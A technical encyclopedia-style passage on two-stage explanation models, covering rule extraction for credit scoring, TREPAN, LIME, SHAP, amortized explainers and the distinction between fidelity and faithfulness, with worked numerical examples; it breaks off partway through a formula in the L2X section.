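# Two-stage explanation models: pairing a complex predictor with an interpretable explainer

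## What a two-stage explanation model is

A two-stage explanation model combines a system that makes predictions with another that explains them. The predictor is a complex model, usually a neural network, whose outputs people act on, such as credit decisions or diagnoses. The explainer is a second model or procedure that describes the predictor in a form people can read, such as a short list of rules or a paragraph of text. Engineers build such pairs when the most accurate model is too complicated for anyone to follow.

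In bank lending, for example, Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2003), in *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation*, extracted if-then rules from neural networks that classify loan applicants as good or bad risks. A 2004 follow-up by Mues, Huysmans and colleagues, *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, lists the rules for one data set of 3,123 loan records from a major Benelux financial institution. The network takes 33 inputs, whereas the five rules use seven attributes in total. One rule classes applicants as bad risks if they have €12.40 or less in savings and belong to a certain economic sector. Another does the same for applicants who want a second-hand car, earn more than €719, own no property, have €12.40 or less in savings and have been clients for three years or less. Applicants to whom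 no rule applies are classed as good risks. Mues and colleagues also rearrange the rules into a decision tree with 12 branching points, which checks savings first and immediately classes anyone with more than €12.40 as a good risk.

Here the network is the predictor and the tree is the explainer. The tree is also a surrogate, because it is a simple predictive model that imitates the network's outputs. A bank that uses the pair takes its decision from the network and its reason from the tree. The tree's reason may not be the network's reason, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from this possibility.

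### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Fidelity is agreement between outputs. Write $f$ for the predictor, $g$ for the surrogate and $D$ for a stated distribution of inputs. Then

$$\mathrm{fidelity}_D(f,g)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\,g(x)=f(x)\,\big].$$

To estimate fidelity, one runs both models on inputs not used to fit the surrogate and counts the share on which they agree. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, define fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same class. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) instead uses the $F_1$ score, which combines precision and recall, for yes-or-no outputs and mean squared error for numerical ones.

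The formula does not include the correct answer. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) distinguish fidelity from accuracy. Accuracy measures how well a model's outputs match the truth, while fidelity measures how well the surrogate's outputs match the predictor's, whether or not the predictor is right. Either can be higher than the other. On Craven and Shavlik's data set of DNA promoter sequences, the extracted tree was correct on 87.6% of test examples but agreed with its network on only 85.7%. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate closely matched a neural network's predictions of medical insurance costs but predicted the actual costs poorly. Mues and colleagues report that the credit rules classify unseen applicants very accurately, which is evidence that the rules are a good credit model but does not show how often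 they agree with the network.

The choice of $D$ matters as much as the count. Suppose a network approves 95 applicants in every 100. A surrogate that approves everybody has a fidelity of 0.95 but explains none of the network's decisions, including the rejections, which are the ones people ask about. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of explanation metrics, suggests computing fidelity separately for each class. It also describes local fidelity, where $D$ covers only the neighbourhood of a single input. A surrogate can match the network closely near one applicant and poorly across the whole population, or the reverse.

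Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they concede that the field has no formal definition of it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) uses a stricter, causal definition, under which a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combine to produce the decision. In practice, a builder needs to know whether the explanation is right about what the predictor's output depends on, or about how the predictor computed it. If the tree attributes an unfavorable decision to an applicant's savings, a larger balance should change the network's output.

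Plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's usage, is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. An explanation can be plausible and false.

An explainer can have high fidelity and still give the wrong reason for a prediction. Imagine a bank whose long-standing clients nearly all own property. The network uses only years as a client, and the tree uses only property ownership. The two agree on almost all of the bank's records, but the tree gives the wrong reason every time, and a rejected applicant who buys a flat because of its explanation will be rejected again. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, researchers who use fidelity to test faithfulness rely on an assumption they seldom state, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This assumption does not hold for the network and tree in the bank example.

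Recent measurements suggest that it fails in practice too. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven large language models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. It measured how strongly each model favoured one answer, and how much this changed when each sentence of the prompt was deleted in turn. Across pairs of models, the median agreement (squared correlation) was 0.718 for the predictions and 0.451 for the effects of the deletions. Models that gave similar answers often relied on different sentences. Two things limit how far this result applies to a tree imitating a network. The models compared were all large language models, none of them readable. The gap also narrowed when the correct answer was held fixed, and reversed on questions that both models got right, so part of the agreement on predictions came from both models favouring the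 correct answer.

An explainer's output can most easily be plausible without being faithful when people supply its training data. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations. It learns to produce reasons that a person would find good, but nothing in its training ties those reasons to the predictor. They also consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. They suggest that this may be the worst case, because the judge will believe the explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

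An explanation can also be useful without accurately describing what the predictor did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when the predictor is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the predictor when punctuation was highlighted, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not explain its predictions.

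Conversely, the credit rules can look wrong and may still be right. Take an applicant outside the penalised sector who has been a client for two years, owns no property, has €10 in savings and wants a second-hand car. The rules class this person as a good risk on an income of €700 and a bad risk on €800. A loan officer would find this hard to believe, but the network may behave in exactly this way. If it does, the odd rule is the most valuable part of the explanation, because it exposes a quirk that someone should investigate. This is a good reason to keep human opinion out of tests of faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend. Their own reason is that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one.

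Perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, because an explanation simpler than the predictor leaves something out, and the omission will matter for some inputs. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) quotes Cynthia Rudin's objection that an explanation that left nothing out would make the predictor redundant. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose grading faithfulness by task or by region of the input space instead. An explainer might be good enough for film reviews but useless for question answering, or reliable for only one kind of applicant.

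### Three choices that fix the design

Anyone pairing a predictor with an explainer has to decide what information the explainer gets. With black-box access, the explainer can only query the predictor and observe its outputs. With fuller access, it can also use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes, or activations, the vectors of numbers inside the network at a given layer and position. Often the predictor's owner makes this decision. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave the Claude and GPT-5 model families out of their comparison because users can't get output probabilities or activations from those models.

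Designers must also choose when to train the explainer. They can train it after the predictor is finished, with the predictor frozen, or train the two together. Joint training changes the predictor, which is a drawback if it already works well, but can also make it easier to explain.

The remaining choice is whether the prediction depends on the explanation. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) calls two of the possible orders "predict-then-explain" and "explain-then-predict". If the explanation comes first and is the final stage's only input, the prediction can depend only on what the explanation contains. If the explanation comes afterwards, removing the explainer would not change any prediction.

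A language model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, differs from a two-stage explanation because a single model writes both the reasoning and the answer. The reasoning may be part of the computation that produces the answer or, as *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes it, a rationalisation after the fact. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) gives evidence of rationalisation on some tasks, where a simple classifier can predict the final answer from the model's activations before the written reasoning begins.

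Three arrangements recur often enough to need names.

| Arrangement | What the explainer works from | When it learns | Does the prediction pass through the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate fitted afterwards | The predictor's outputs | After the predictor | No |
| Selector followed by a second predictor | The full input | Usually together with the second predictor | Yes |
| Verbalizer reading activations | The predictor's activations | After the predictor | No |

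A surrogate does not reduce the predictor's accuracy, because it leaves the predictor unchanged, and it works on a system already in service. Craven and Shavlik's method only needs to query the network, and they point out that it would work equally well on other kinds of opaque model. However, the surrogate's reasons may not be the causes of the predictor's output. The surrogate also cannot explain that output when the two disagree. On Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease data, the surrogate tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test patients, so it gave a different diagnosis for about 6%.

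With a selector, one network picks out part of the input, such as a few sentences of a review, and a second network predicts from that part alone. This guarantees that the second network had no direct access to the rest of the input, which no surrogate can do. But the builder has to design the system this way from the start, so the method can't be applied to a predictor already in use, and accuracy may suffer. Lyu and colleagues cite some studies in which more interpretable models performed worse and others in which explanations improved performance. The selector, which has access to the whole input, is usually opaque too, so its choice of sentences remains unexplained.

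A verbalizer is a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them in words. Like a surrogate, it leaves the predictor unchanged, and its free-text descriptions can mention things the predictor never wrote. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a verbalizer at Anthropic to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested. Their training rewards descriptions that let another model reconstruct the activations, but it does not explicitly reward true ones. The descriptions sometimes contain confabulations, which are claims that the input contradicts or does not support. For example, given a text about a dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king whom the text never mentions. Even a correct description of an activation may not explain the predictor's output.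 Lyu and colleagues warn that a translation model may encode a sentence's grammar without using it to translate.

### Origins

The idea began with rule extraction, which tries to turn a trained neural network into rules that people can read. Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano published a method for medical diagnosis in 1988, and about a dozen others followed over the next seven years. Most of these methods required a special network architecture or training procedure, or assumed that each hidden unit behaved like an on-off switch. In 1995, Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN, an algorithm without these requirements. It uses the trained network as an oracle, collecting its answers to inputs and growing a decision tree that reproduces them. On heart-disease data, the network was correct on 84.5% of test patients, the tree extracted from it on 81.8%, and a standard decision tree trained directly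 on the data on 71.0%. The extracted tree thus kept most of the network's accuracy advantage over the standard tree.

The credit-scoring work came out of this tradition, and Mues and colleagues already called their procedure a "two-step process" in which they extracted the rules and then drew them so that a credit officer could use them. General-purpose explainers arrived in 2016 and 2017 with LIME, which fits a small model around a single prediction, and SHAP, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to an output. LIME keeps TREPAN's central method of querying the predictor and fitting something simple to the answers, but, according to *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), the simple model only has to agree with the predictor near the one case it explains.

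## Fitting a simple model to the predictor's outputs

Anyone who can query a predictor can make training data for an explainer, because the predictor supplies the labels. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the inputs to query.
2. Run the predictor on them and record its outputs.
3. Fit a readable model, such as a small tree or a short weighted sum, to those outputs.
4. Measure fidelity on inputs kept out of the fitting, and report it with the explanation.

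Methods differ mainly in which inputs they use to query the predictor. Queries across the whole range of inputs produce a global surrogate, which stands in for the predictor everywhere, while queries clustered around one input produce a local surrogate, which describes a single prediction. According to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), some authors call surrogates proxy models and refer to the fitting as model distillation or student-teacher training.

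### A tree for the whole predictor

TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's tree-growing algorithm, starts by relabelling the training examples with the network's outputs. An ordinary algorithm would split only these examples, leaving fewer at each level of the tree. The heart-disease data set has 303 patients, of whom about 273 were available for training in each round of testing. After four levels of even splits, each node would hold about 17 patients, too few to choose the next split well. TREPAN therefore generates artificial patients who meet all the conditions on the path to the node, and queries the network for their diagnoses. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples, real and artificial combined, to choose each split.

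TREPAN generates an artificial patient by drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the training data. Each value is realistic by itself, but the combination may not be, because the method ignores most relationships between features. Part of a small tree may therefore describe the network's outputs for patients who could not exist.

At each stage TREPAN expands the node $n$ with the largest value of

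$$\mathrm{reach}(n)\times\big(1-\mathrm{fidelity}(n)\big),$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that 30% of inputs reach, with 90% agreement, scores 0.030. It comes before a node that 5% of inputs reach with 50% agreement, which scores 0.025. The rule spends a limited number of branches where they raise overall fidelity most. It also tends to neglect rare groups of patients.

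The splits can combine several conditions. An "m-of-n" split tests whether at least $m$ of $n$ conditions hold, so "2 of {a, b, c}" covers three pairs in one step. TREPAN finds the best single condition first, then adds others as long as they improve the split. A node becomes a leaf when the queries show, with 95% confidence, that the network gives the same class to at least 95% of the inputs reaching it. The builder also sets a maximum size, which was 15 branching points in these experiments.

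Across the four data sets that Craven and Shavlik used, fidelity was lowest for the DNA promoters and highest, at 95.9%, for congressional voting records. The most striking reduction in size was for recognising protein-coding regions in DNA, where the tree that TREPAN extracted averaged 10 branching points and agreed with the network on 92.4% of test examples. A standard tree trained directly on the data had 155 branching points. This comparison slightly favours TREPAN, because its splits pack in more conditions. Counting every listed condition, the sizes were 36 and 155.

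### LIME: a weighted sum around one input

A tree with 15 branching points is unlikely to come close to matching the outputs of an image classifier or a large text model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) therefore proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a separate model around each prediction.

To explain how a classifier labelled a document, LIME first represents the document as a list of ones, one for each distinct word. It then removes random sets of words, changing their ones to zeros, and runs the classifier on each shortened text. For images, it greys out patches of similar pixels instead. The explanation is about words or patches even if the classifier uses other inputs, such as numerical word vectors. Finally, LIME fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs, giving more influence to the texts that differ least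 from the original.

In symbols, let $x$ be the original input, $z$ a perturbed version and $z'$ its list of ones and zeros. With $f$ the predictor's probability for one class, LIME looks for

$$\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $G$ is the set of permitted surrogates, usually weighted sums. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between $x$ and $z$ grows, and the width $\sigma$ controls how fast it shrinks. The penalty $\Omega$ keeps the explanation short. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any sum that used more than $K$ words. Searching every set of $K$ words would take too long, so they chose the words with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refitted the coefficients by least squares.

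Explaining one prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop with 5,000 perturbed samples. Explaining one from the Inception image network took about ten minutes, presumably nearly all of it spent running the network.

An example from the LIME paper shows how explanations can help a builder find a flaw that a classifier's accuracy doesn't reveal. A classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. The classifier had learned a quirk of the data set, in which "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

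Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on classifiers whose important features they knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review, then had LIME pick ten words to explain each prediction. LIME recovered over 90% of the words that the classifiers used. The conditions were favourable because the classifiers were simple and ten words were enough to include every feature they used for a review.

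LIME can fail on harder predictors in two ways, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) acknowledge. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no selection of patches can express its reason. And if the predictor's output curves sharply even close to $x$, no weighted sum will match it. They propose measuring the fit on the perturbed samples and showing the result to the user. That is better than reporting nothing, but it tests the surrogate on the same samples used to fit it. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, knew of no LIME implementation that sets some samples aside for testing, so the surrogate can overfit when there are few samples. A builder can easily fix this by generating a second batch and measuring the fit on that.

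Local explanations can also give a rough view of the whole predictor. Ribeiro and colleagues select a few predictions whose explanations together cover as many of the influential features as possible. At each step, they add the prediction that contributes the most new coverage, so a reader with time for only a few explanations sees less repetition.

### How the width decides the explanation

A predictor with a single input shows how much the fitted model depends on the width. Suppose the predictor outputs 1 when $x$ is above 0, and 0 otherwise. We want to explain its output at $x=0.5$. We draw perturbed inputs $a$ from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation $\sigma$, record the outputs, and fit a straight line.

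Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, call this version of LIME C-LIME. It needs no closeness weights, because the normal distribution already puts most samples near the input. They proved that, with many samples, the slope approaches

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(a,f(a)\big)}{\sigma^2},\qquad\text{which here equals}\qquad \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\sigma}\right),$$

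where $\varphi(t)=e^{-t^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$ is the standard normal density. Three widths give three quite different explanations:

| Width σ | Share of samples with output 0 | Slope of the line | Mean squared error of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00003% | 0.00001 | 0.0000003 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.48 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 46% | 0.08 | 0.091 |

At a sampling width of 0.1, almost no samples cross the threshold, so the line is flat and $x$ appears not to matter. With a few thousand samples, the slope will almost certainly be exactly zero. At 0.5, the line is steep and $x$ appears to matter a lot. At 5, the slope falls again because the single jump is spread over a wide range of $x$. The line is steepest when the width equals the distance from the input to the threshold.

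All three lines are correct least-squares fits to the same predictor at the same point, but they describe changes of different sizes. A person who could only change $x$ by 0.1 should learn that this would make no difference, while someone who could change it by 1 should learn about the threshold. The builder should choose the width based on the size of change the user cares about, and report it. Fidelity is not a suitable basis for this choice, because the flat line has by far the smallest error. Repeating the fit at several widths is a quick way to check whether the explanation depends on the width.

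Narrow widths can also make explanations less stable. Agarwal and colleagues bounded how fast the coefficients can change as the explained input moves. If the predictor's gradient never exceeds $M$, the bound is $M/(2\sigma)$, so halving the width doubles the bound. In their theory, more samples are needed at both very small and very large widths, although far fewer than the theoretical number were enough in their experiments.

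SmoothGrad, an older method for neural networks, averages the predictor's gradient over random perturbations of the input. C-LIME, which fits a linear model to the predictor's outputs, converges to the same average if the predictor is smooth and both methods draw perturbations from the same normal distribution. Someone with only black-box access to the predictor can therefore use C-LIME to estimate its average gradient.

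### What LIME's coefficients estimate

For tables of numbers, the standard LIME software divides each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. To create each artificial applicant, it picks a bin at random for every feature and draws a value from that bin. The surrogate's inputs are only ones and zeros, which record whether each value fell in the same bin as the real applicant's. An explanation might therefore give a coefficient to "savings between €500 and €2,000" rather than to savings.

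Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what these coefficients converge to when the predictor is itself a weighted sum, $f(x)=a_1x_1+\dots+a_dx_d+b$. This is the easiest possible case, because the right answer is already visible in the predictor. Their formula amounts to

$$\beta_j=a_j\,\big(m_j^{\text{in}}-m_j^{\text{out}}\big),$$

where $m_j^{\text{in}}$ is the average value of feature $j$ among samples in the applicant's bin, $m_j^{\text{out}}$ is the average among samples outside it, and closer samples count more in both. A feature that the predictor ignores has $a_j=0$ and gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. LIME therefore does not invent influences in this case.

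The second factor can distort the explanation because it depends on the bin, the applicant's position in it and the width. In one experiment the predictor was $10x_1-10x_2$, so both features mattered equally. At a width of 1, LIME gave them coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. Samples outside the applicant's bin lie on both sides of it, and at this width their average happened to equal the average inside. By the formula, the coefficient would have the wrong sign at still smaller widths.

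Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that users should not draw strong conclusions from the size of the coefficients. They also find that the surrogate's output at the explained input generally differs from the predictor's, even though the predictor is linear. They think there is still no principled way to choose the width. The software's default width grows with the number of features, regardless of how the predictor behaves near the applicant.

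Their first analysis assumed normally distributed data and slightly simplified weights. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), by the same two authors, drops these assumptions and covers some non-linear predictors. Features that the predictor ignores still get a coefficient of zero. The coefficients depend only on which bins the applicant's values fall into, so two applicants in the same bins get the same explanation, while a small move across a boundary can change it completely. The method can produce misleading artefacts for predictors built from decision trees, such as random forests, which are common choices for tabular data.

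The results for other kinds of data are more reassuring, though they also concern simple cases. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives the coefficients for text and finds them meaningful for linear models and simple trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that, for smooth image models, a patch's coefficient resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. Integrated gradients is an attribution method that averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image to the real one.

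### SHAP: sharing out the prediction

LIME's designers chose its weights by judgement. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which derives its weights from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff.

For a set of features $S$, let $v(S)$ be the predictor's average output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the others vary according to the baseline. With $M$ features in all, feature $i$ receives

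$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

To compute feature $i$'s attribution with this formula, we reveal the features one at a time, in some order, and note how much the average output changes when feature $i$ is revealed. We then average this change over all possible orders. The attributions always add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline average, $v(\varnothing)$.

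Take a predictor that multiplies two inputs, $f=x_1x_2$, and explain its output of 1 at the point $(1,1)$. As the baseline, let each input be an independent fair coin that lands on 0 or 1. With nothing revealed, the average output is $1/4$. Revealing that either input is 1 raises it to $1/2$, and revealing both raises it to 1. If $x_1$ comes first, it adds $1/4$. If it comes second, it adds $1/2$. So

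$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac38,\qquad \phi_1+\phi_2=\tfrac34=1-\tfrac14.$$

These numbers depend on the baseline as much as on the predictor. If each coin landed on 1 nine times in ten, the average output would be 0.81, and each input would receive only 0.095.

Lundberg and Lee showed that a weighted regression gives the same values. Let $z$ be a list of ones and zeros that marks which features are revealed, and write $|z|$ for the number of ones. The Shapley values minimise

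$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(v(z)-\phi_0-\sum_i\phi_i z_i\Big)^2,\qquad \pi(z)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}.$$

The weight is infinite when $z$ includes none or all of the features, so the surrogate must be exact in both cases. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for R and Python, traces this regression form to 1988 work by Charnes and colleagues.

In the coin example, the two exact conditions are $\phi_0=1/4$ and $\phi_1+\phi_2=3/4$. The other two masks each reveal one input, and they have equal weights and an average output of $1/2$. The best fit is again $3/8$ for each input, so the surrogate gives $1/4+3/8=5/8$ at these masks, which is too high by $1/8$. A sum cannot represent an output that requires both inputs, so the regression spreads the error evenly across the two masks. The method forces the attributions to add up to the prediction, so the fact that they do is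 no evidence that the surrogate fits at other masks.

Other weights would give other attributions. If the weights were LIME-style, with each hidden feature halving a mask's weight, and the surrogate did not have to be exact, the same four average outputs would give each input $5/12$ instead of $3/8$, and the surrogate's output at $(1,1)$ would be $35/36$ instead of 1. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an earlier paper on the same idea, found on a larger scale that LIME's weights and the Shapley weights credit non-linear effects to features differently. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) describes the Shapley values as the result of one carefully chosen weighting among several. Lundberg and Lee defend this choice on the grounds that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions they consider desirable, including that the attributions add up to the prediction.

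Computing exact Shapley values requires $v$ for every subset of features, and 20 features have over a million subsets. KernelSHAP, the version that needs only black-box access, runs the regression on a sample of these subsets. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) points out that the regression is guaranteed to return the Shapley values only when it includes every subset. In Lundberg and Lee's simulations, however, the estimates came close with far fewer. The *shapr* package draws subsets in proportion to their Shapley weights and always includes the empty and full subsets.

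### Filling in the hidden features

Computing $v(S)$ is a harder problem because most predictors need a value for every feature. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the average output given the revealed features, so the hidden features should take values that are likely alongside the revealed ones. To simplify the calculation, they often treat the features as independent and fill in the hidden ones with values from other records, regardless of what is revealed.

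The two versions can disagree about which features matter. In the example of the bank whose network uses only years as a client, suppose that half the clients are long-standing and that exactly those clients own property. The network outputs 1 for long-standing clients and 0 for the rest, so a long-standing client's output is $1/2$ above the average, and this difference is divided between the two features. Under the definition, each feature gets $1/4$ because each determines the other. Under independence, years as a client gets the full $1/2$ and property gets nothing.

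The independent version correctly shows what the network uses. However, it queries the network about long-standing clients without property. The bank has no such clients, and the network's behaviour on these inputs may be arbitrary. The conditional version avoids such clients but assigns credit to a feature that the network ignores. *shapr* is designed for conditional values, while other tools assume independence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which proposes a reporting checklist for such methods, notes that KernelSHAP's correctness depends on how it computes $v$. A SHAP chart is therefore hard to interpret if it omits how $v$ was computed.

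### One framework for eight methods

Han and colleagues showed that LIME, KernelSHAP and six other attribution methods all fit a linear surrogate $g$ to the predictor around the explained input $x_0$. They do this by minimising the average mismatch between $g$ and the predictor over a set of perturbations. The methods differ in how they perturb the input and in whether they match the predictor's outputs or its gradients.

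| Method | How it perturbs the input | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Hides random sets of features, favouring small changes | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Hides random sets of features, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Hides one feature at a time | Outputs |
| C-LIME | Adds normally distributed noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds normally distributed noise | Gradients |
| Plain gradient | Adds noise that shrinks towards zero | Gradients |
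| Integrated gradients | Scales the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | Scales the whole input by a factor close to 1 | Gradients |

The methods often disagree about one prediction even when they all work correctly, because they measure different effects. For example, suppose a linear predictor gives savings a weight of 0.2, and an applicant has savings of 10. The methods that add noise report 0.2, the effect of one more unit of savings. The methods that hide or scale features report $0.2\times10=2$, the effect of having these savings rather than none. Someone who took 2 to be the effect of one more unit would overestimate the benefit of saving more by a factor of ten.

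A surrogate fitted by hiding features can also miss a feature's effect, because hiding tests each feature at only two values, the actual one and the replacement. Suppose the output is $\sin(wx)$, the actual value is $x_0=\pi/w$, and the replacement is 0. The output is 0 at both values, so the feature appears irrelevant, although the output rises to 1 halfway between them.

Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that would recover the predictor exactly if the predictor were as simple as the surrogate. By this standard, they recommend methods that add noise for continuous features and methods that hide features for yes-or-no features. None of the eight methods meets the standard for features with several distinct values, so a builder would have to design suitable perturbations.

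Experiments support choosing perturbations that match the explanation's intended use. In one set of experiments, researchers trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 national statistics. For 100 test cases, they changed the features that each explanation method ranked as least important. If the ranking is good, these changes should barely affect the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP and the other methods that hide or scale features did best when the researchers set features to zero. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when they added noise instead. A comparison of explainers can therefore favour one simply because of the perturbations it uses.

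The framework makes the choice explicit, but Han and colleagues prove that no surrogate simpler than the predictor fits well in every neighbourhood. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a local explanation supports firm conclusions only if one can assume that the predictor is simple or stable nearby.

### Surrogates for language-model classifiers

Recent work has mostly adapted these methods to particular kinds of predictor. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, cites versions for graph neural networks, survival models and health risks that change over time. Large language models are harder to explain this way, because a list of weighted words is often a poor summary of why a model classified a long text as it did.

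Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, built a global surrogate called ProtoSurE that works with whole sentences. It splits a text into sentences, and a neural encoder turns each one into a vector. ProtoSurE compares this vector with a set of learned prototypes, which are also vectors. Each prototype has a readable label, the closest sentence in the training data. A linear classifier converts the similarities into a score for each class, and the scores for all the sentences add up to the prediction.

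In one illustration, a hotel review praises a spotless room, helpful staff and a good breakfast. The sentence about the room has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness, and that prototype has a weight of 0.95 for the positive class. Multiplying the two gives the sentence's contribution of 0.87. The sentences about staff and breakfast contribute 0.70 and 0.45. The positive class therefore scores 2.02, against 0.45 for the negative class, and the user can see how much each sentence contributed.

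ProtoSurE learns from the language model's classifications, without correct labels. Its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CrossEntropy}(\hat y,\tilde y)+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{proto}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{diversity}},$$

where the first term penalises disagreement between the language model's class $\hat y$ and the surrogate's prediction $\tilde y$. The second term rewards each prototype for lying close to at least one training sentence, and the third keeps the prototypes distinct from one another.

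Across four open language models and four data sets, Wei and colleagues report an average fidelity of 89.6%. The detailed results for three of the models range from 70.2%, for Llama-3.2-3B on the encyclopedia data set DBpedia, to 98.6%, for Qwen2.5-7B on hotel reviews. These results average 89.0%, although the paper gives 87.4%. After training on only 128 examples, the surrogate agreed with Llama-3.1-8B on 96.5% of hotel reviews, and after 1,024 it agreed on 98.4%.

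During training, ProtoSurE also uses scores for how much each word influenced the language model. Wei and colleagues computed these from the model's gradients and attention layers, which black-box access does not provide. Leaving the scores out lowered average fidelity for Llama-3.1-8B only slightly, from 91.9% to 91.1% on three data sets. Wei and colleagues also applied ProtoSurE to GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, but their comparison for that model covers faithfulness scores and not agreement.

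The other limit is the encoder, because a user can check that 0.92 times 0.95 is 0.87 but cannot see why the encoder gave that sentence a similarity of 0.92. Wei and colleagues tried between 10 and 4,000 prototypes and found that most of their faithfulness measures improved as the number grew, so a builder has to give up some of that improvement to keep the list short enough to read.

At the lowest reported fidelity, the surrogate disagrees with the language model on about three texts in ten. Comparing the two outputs takes almost no computation, so a system can check for a mismatch before showing an explanation and withhold the explanation if it finds one.

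## Training a network to pick out the inputs that matter

LIME and KernelSHAP fit a new surrogate for every prediction they explain, and each fit can take thousands of queries to the predictor. This may be too slow for a bank that has to explain every rejection. The alternative is to train a neural network as the explainer. Training takes a lot of computation, but afterwards each explanation takes one forward pass, a single run of the input through the network. Researchers call such explainers amortized, because the computation used in training is spread over all the later explanations.

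In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) timed both approaches on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. KernelSHAP took about 454 minutes to explain 1,000 images, while their trained explainer took 2.4 seconds. Training the explainer took about 694 minutes, so it saves time overall once there are more than roughly 1,530 images to explain. On Imagenette, a smaller set of larger photographs, the threshold is about 135 images.

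If KernelSHAP's estimate for one applicant looks unreliable, a builder can draw more samples to improve it. A trained explainer is faster but doesn't allow this, because it returns the same attributions for that applicant every time, even if they are wrong. If the bank updates its predictor, the explanations will still describe the old one until someone retrains the explainer.

### L2X: keeping the most informative features

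*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, which trains a selector to keep the $k$ features that give the most information about the predictor's output. The user chooses $k$. For a film-review classifier, the explanation might be ten words from the review.

Information here means mutual information, the amount by which knowing the selected features reduces uncertainty about the output. Chen and colleagues proved that the best possible selector picks, for each input $x$,

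$$S^*(x)=\arg\max_{|S|=k}\;\sum_y f_y(x)\,\log p(y\mid x_S),$$

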